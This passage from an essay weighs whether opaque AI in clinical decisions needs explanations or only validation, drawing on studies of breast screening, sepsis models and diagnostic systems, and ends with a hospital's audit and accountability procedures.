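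Mishra accepts that some current standards require this kind of access, but rejects the third premise because the profession could write new standards. The doctor can find out how confident the network is, how often it has been right on similar tasks, and how it compares with junior and senior doctors. She could then use its output as she would a laboratory test result.

Suppose she examines a patient and puts the chance of a stroke at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. The network flags 90% of scans with a stroke and 10% of scans without one. If it flags this scan, the new odds are

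(3 / 7) × (0.90 / 0.10) = 27 / 7

which is a probability of 27/34, or about 79%. If it doesn't flag the scan, the probability falls to about 5%. An expert witness could check whether the doctor reasoned roughly like this without knowing how the network works.

The calculation assumes that the network adds new evidence. If the doctor and the network both responded to the same shadow, she would count it twice and 79% would be too high. Epic's first sepsis model created this risk by using antibiotic orders. To find out how much a flag adds, the hospital would have to check how many flagged patients had a stroke among those whose risk doctors had already put at about 30%.

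Mishra also requires that patients whose doctors follow the new standard do at least about as well as patients do now. Mishra concedes that if nobody can find a standard that achieves this, the argument from opacity succeeds for medical decisions.

An accurate model is not enough to meet this condition. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. The advice didn't help because they usually kept their first answer when the system's answer was different. In another experiment, recruiters did worse and put in less effort with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate. Neither experiment was medical, but both suggest that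 a hospital should test its doctors and its model together.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew how

The philosopher Sune Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, gives names to the two sides. On the Validation View, a clinician may use an opaque system's output if the system has passed the kind of testing that drugs and devices go through. On the Explanation View, she also needs an explanation of why it produced that output. (This is not the Holm who wrote with Ploug.)

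London, who compared opaque models to aspirin and lithium, is a leading defender of validation. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) adds the example of citrus fruit, which protected sailors from scurvy long before anyone knew why. It also describes a case in which knowing a mechanism misled doctors. Dopamine makes the kidneys produce more urine, so doctors gave it to patients to prevent acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Randomised trials later linked it to more kidney injury and more deaths.

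Durán and Jongsma defend a stricter version of the Validation View, which they call computational reliabilism. As Buijsman explains it, a doctor can trust a system's recommended dose of chemotherapy if a reliable process produced it. A good test score alone doesn't make a process reliable. A system that predicts criminality from photographs of faces might score well but would fail Durán and Jongsma's standard, because experts don't accept facial structure as a sign of criminality.

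Asking experts whether a model's inputs are suitable evidence is a useful safeguard when the unsuitable evidence is obvious. It would be less useful against the pneumonia network that recognised hospitals by their metal markers. Experts accept chest X-rays as evidence of pneumonia, so they would not have objected until someone discovered that the network was using the markers.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

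Pierce and colleagues endorse an objection from Véliz and others that aspirin works the same way from year to year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. A developer can prevent this by freezing the model, but the patients and their treatment will still change.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals used an Epic model to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. In *Putting explainable AI in context*, Theunissen and Browning (2022) think this was defensible at first, when hospitals had little else to go on. Eight months later the virus had mutated, it was infecting a wider range of people, and doctors knew much more about treating it. By then, they argue, hospitals needed an independent test to justify still using the model.

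Validation can also miss a model's failures in rare groups of patients. Suppose a model is right for 95% of patients overall but only 50% of a group that makes up 1% of them. Bringing that group up to 95% would raise the overall figure by less than half a percentage point, so the failure is almost invisible in that figure. A validation study of 1,000 patients would include only about ten people from the group. Drug trials have the same weakness, so this isn't a reason to hold AI to a different standard, but a claim that a model is "validated" should always come with a description of the patients it was tested on.

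A model's reported accuracy should come with a definition of the disease, because two models could report the same accuracy while predicting different things. Pierce and colleagues cite a review that found 44 definitions of acute kidney injury among models built to predict it. Most claimed to follow the same international guideline, but most interpretations of it left out urine output, the guideline's strongest predictor of patient outcomes.

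Even with a good study of the right patients, a doctor can't tell whether the model is wrong about the person in front of her. Pierce and colleagues concede this, but they think accuracy is usually enough to justify treating the current patient. Drug trials can't predict who will have an allergic reaction either, as a defender of validation could point out, but a doctor can ask about allergies and watch the patient after the first dose, whereas a wrong prediction may give no sign until the disease has progressed.

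These problems don't show that explanations would do better. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen by shining light through it. Doctors understand this principle well, yet Theunissen and Browning report that manufacturers and researchers had tested the technology in a mostly white community, and that it often overestimated oxygen levels in people with darker skin. A study published in late 2020 showed the error by comparing the device's readings with measurements from arterial blood.

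### A trial of AI in breast screening

The best evidence that AI can help patients without anyone explaining its outputs comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

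| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening doesn't detect and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. In the trial, the rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. It did rule out an increase of 20% or more, which was the test the researchers had set in advance. Radiologists also had less reading to do with AI.

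This comes close to meeting Mishra's condition. Because the trial tested radiologists and software together, its results include the effects of any overreliance. Interval cancers also matter more directly to patients than an accuracy score does, though they are not the same as deaths.

The rate of 1.55 per 1,000 means that about 82 women in the AI group had an interval cancer. If one of them asked her hospital what went wrong, the trial would help it justify using the software, but wouldn't show whether her cancer was visible at screening or whether a second radiologist would have found it. The hospital could check its log to see whether the software had sent her mammogram to only one reader. It could then mix the old image with others and ask several radiologists to read them without knowing the outcome. If most of them saw the cancer, the hospital would have to explain why its system had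 missed it, and could do so without knowing how the software calculated its rating.

### A diagnostic system in simulated cases

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports a comparison in which Microsoft's system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes the system as simulating a panel of clinical experts.

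These are large differences, even though a hospital would usually refer the hardest cases to specialists. But the study is better evidence of the system's ability to diagnose than of how patients would fare if doctors used it. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation didn't establish patient outcomes and that a hospital study is planned. Nobody yet knows how often doctors would reject the system's correct diagnoses or accept its wrong ones.

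If a hospital used the system and it missed a patient's disease, the 83% figure wouldn't show whether her doctor should have noticed the mistake. A saved record of the system's questions and test requests would help more, because a specialist could see, for example, that it never asked about recent travel. If the hospital study goes well, a hospital that declines to use the system may also have to justify that choice to patients whose diseases its doctors missed.

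### Do doctors explain themselves any better?

Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics of opaque AI apply a double standard. People can't observe their own brains at work, and they often construct reasons for a decision after making it. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Da Silva, 2023) applies a similar argument to medicine, where doctors often make decisions without fully understanding the underlying causes. Mishra also questions how well the reasons doctors give match their actual reasoning.

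One reply is that a doctor's reasons are useful even if they don't describe her thinking accurately. If she says she gave antibiotics because of a raised lactate, colleagues can ask why she didn't give them to another patient with the same result. She may then realise she was wrong and act differently the next day. If she keeps making the mistake or lies about it, her regulator can stop her practising. A model can't take responsibility for a reason in this way, and a developer has to retrain or replace it to change what it does.

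In one respect, a model's decision is easier to investigate than a doctor's. An expert can run a saved model on the same patient's data a thousand times, changing one fact each time. Nobody can retest a doctor this way, because the doctor already knows how the case turned out.

The double-standard argument is therefore a good answer to anyone who wants a perfect record of a model's reasoning but accepts much less from doctors. Doctors still have to give reasons, though, because they are accountable for the treatment. Buijsman makes the related point that although people's explanations are imperfect, others can judge them, and we probably wouldn't put so much effort into giving and assessing them if they didn't improve our decisions.

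### Do patients have a right to the model's reasons?

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure responds to the double-standard argument in a 2021 paper. As Da Silva summarises it, individuals may reason badly, but courts and review bodies make up for this with open procedures and public reasons. Maclure sees nothing equivalent for opaque AI. He argues that decisions affecting people's vital interests are legitimate only if those people can get reasons for them, so the law should require organisations to be able to "explain and justify" algorithmic decisions.

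Da Silva replies that this demand can mean two things. If it means that people must know how the model works, it faces the usual objections, including that post-hoc explanations are unreliable and that requiring explainability may reduce accuracy. If it means that someone must justify allowing the model's use, opaque AI can meet it. Before a tool reaches a patient, it may have to pass an ethics board, clinical trials, a safety review and a cost-benefit assessment. Doctors must then follow professional guidelines and obtain consent. Da Silva admits that some tools skip some of these steps and that the standards of evidence are often too low, but would fix this by strengthening the institutions.

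Da Silva tests this view on an imaginary tool that performs well in varied populations and on new data, and leads to better health than the average clinician's recommendations. A SHAP analysis of the tool gives odd results about which inputs matter. Da Silva would investigate further but keep the tool in use. That seems reasonable, since withdrawing it would probably harm patients and the odd results might come from SHAP rather than the tool.

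This is a strong argument about whether to allow a tool, but a weaker one about an individual decision. In *“Just” accuracy?*, Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) accept that an accurate algorithm for allocating livers for transplant may help more patients, but argue that a fair procedure also has to be explainable. Da Silva thinks opaque AI can satisfy a widely used framework for rationing, which includes a right of appeal. A patient low on the list could appeal if her blood results were wrong. But if they were right and she thought the algorithm gave one of them too much weight, she would need to know what weight it had.

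The doctor on the surgical ward could give her own reasons for treating the woman with antibiotics, and no other patient was competing for them. An explanation of the model matters much more to the transplant patient, because the algorithm's ranking may effectively be the decision. Buijsman recommends against using algorithms this way. He argues that a hospital can still use an opaque system if it designs the work so that people can explain the final decision without referring to the system's reasoning.

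### What does a patient need to know to choose a treatment?

Holm accepts that validation is sometimes enough, but not when a doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. In an example Holm takes from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer, recommends removing both breasts and lists the side effects. Her doctor can say that the system is accurate, but not why it predicts that this operation will work better than the alternatives. Holm thinks the doctor needs an explanation because she is responsible for understanding the evidence she presents and fitting it to the patient's values.

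Mishra thinks most patients mainly want to know the likely outcomes, risks and uncertainties of their options. On this view, the woman could make an informed choice if she knew her chances of survival and recurrence with each treatment, even if nobody could explain how the model estimated them. This seems right as long as the estimates are well calibrated for patients like her. Mishra acknowledges that some patients may still consider a medical explanation important to their decision.

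A ranking is harder to use because it may include a judgement about what makes a good outcome. The model may have ranked the treatments by length of life, while the woman cares more about avoiding major surgery. Mishra suggests training the model with two labels for each past patient, one for the best treatment if she wants to live as long as possible and one for the best treatment if she wants to limit harm to her health. The doctor could then ask for the ranking that matches her patient's priorities, and the model could remain opaque. Holm's point about responsibility would still hold, because the doctor would have to find out what the patient wanted and judge whether the evidence applied to her.

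### Explaining the institution behind the model

Theunissen and Browning think both sides rely too much on technical information. They want "institutional explanations", which tell clinicians what the designers were trying to achieve, how medical staff influenced the design, where the system works and how often someone will check it. They compare accuracy scores and heat maps to a surgical consent form, which patients accept because they already trust surgeons' training, licensing and peer oversight.

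One author's friend had finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy when a system predicted that another round would make her cancer less likely to return. Her doctors pressed her to have it, but they couldn't tell her how the developers had trained the system, which cancers it was most reliable for, what factors it considered or when anyone had last evaluated it. Ordinary documentation could have given her doctors most of this information without explaining the model's computation.

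Theunissen and Browning also describe a Google system that detected diabetic eye disease with about 90% accuracy on clear, well-lit photographs. In clinics, where many photographs were blurred or badly lit, it often couldn't read them and burdened the nurses. A buyer would have learned of these problems from an institutional explanation that included tests in such clinics.

They are less convincing about the pneumonia model that scored asthma as protective. They argue that a list of predictive factors would not have resolved the doctors' confusion, because it would not have mentioned intensive care. That is true, but without a readable rule the doctors might not have known they had anything to discuss with the engineers.

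### Do explanations help people fix the system?

Buijsman argues that even people who care only about results should want explanations, because they help correct mistakes. A patient who thinks a decision used the wrong facts needs to see the data, but one who thinks it used bad reasoning needs to see the reasoning. Developers also need to know why an error happened to prevent it from recurring. Pierce and colleagues similarly distinguish today's patient, for whom accuracy is usually enough, from future patients, who will benefit if researchers understand the causes of disease well enough to improve the model.

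The two arguments call for different kinds of explanation. Pierce and colleagues want to know what causes kidney injury, which researchers have to establish by studying patients, while Buijsman wants to know what caused the model's error. He admits that knowing this may not let developers fix the model precisely, since they can often do little more than retrain it on different data. He also accepts that the argument from results no longer counts against an opaque system if, despite these difficulties, it leads to better results than an explainable alternative.

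### What would the hospital have to do?

A hospital that relies on validation has to keep checking the model. Theunissen and Browning call for regular audits, with staff logging and addressing any problems. Da Silva wants independent auditors to check adaptive models after they go on sale, and suggests that developers agree to extra audits if performance falls outside an expected range.

Suppose the invented hospital expects one sepsis alert in seven to be right and gets 350 alerts a month. It should see about 50 true alerts, though the number would usually vary between 37 and 63 by chance. If there are only 30 one month, the hospital should find out why. It also has to review some patients who had no alert, because the alerts can't reveal missed cases.

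The doctors' response to the model could also distort the audit, because the sepsis label depends partly on what staff do. If the alert led the doctor to take a culture and give antibiotics, but the woman's organs were failing because she was bleeding, the records might still count her as a true case of sepsis. Clinicians who don't know which patients had alerts should therefore read a sample of the notes and decide for themselves who had sepsis.

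When a patient is harmed, the hospital needs an incident review as well as an audit. For the woman on the surgical ward, the reviewers would first preserve the model version and its inputs, then check those inputs against her original results. They would interview the doctor about what she saw and why she acted, rerun the model without the colleague's antibiotic order, and look for similar patients. If they found eleven other false alarms after bowel surgery, they could use an attribution method to look for a common cause, then rerun the model to test any cause they suspected. The hospital could turn off alerts for these patients or require a senior doctor to examine them without waiting for an explanation.

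Each of these jobs needs a named person. For the invented hospital, the division might look like this:

| Decision or task | Who answers for it | What that person keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the model | Medical director | Validation results, known limits and the reasons for choosing it |
| Setting the threshold | Head of the sepsis committee | Expected false alarms and missed cases, and minutes of the decision |
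| Keeping the logs | Head of clinical computing | Inputs, model versions, screens shown and staff responses |
| Auditing performance | A senior clinician who didn't help buy the model | Results for each patient group and any action taken |
| Reviewing incidents | Head of patient safety | Findings, the reply to the family and the report to the developer |
| Suspending the model | Senior doctor on duty | The criteria for suspension and a plan for working without it |

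The treating doctor remains responsible for her own examination and treatment. A small hospital may have to share an auditor with others. Any hospital will depend on the developer to preserve old versions of the model and allow experts to rerun them. The hospital should write these terms into the contract before the model issues its first alert, since the developer will have less reason to agree after a patient has been harmed.
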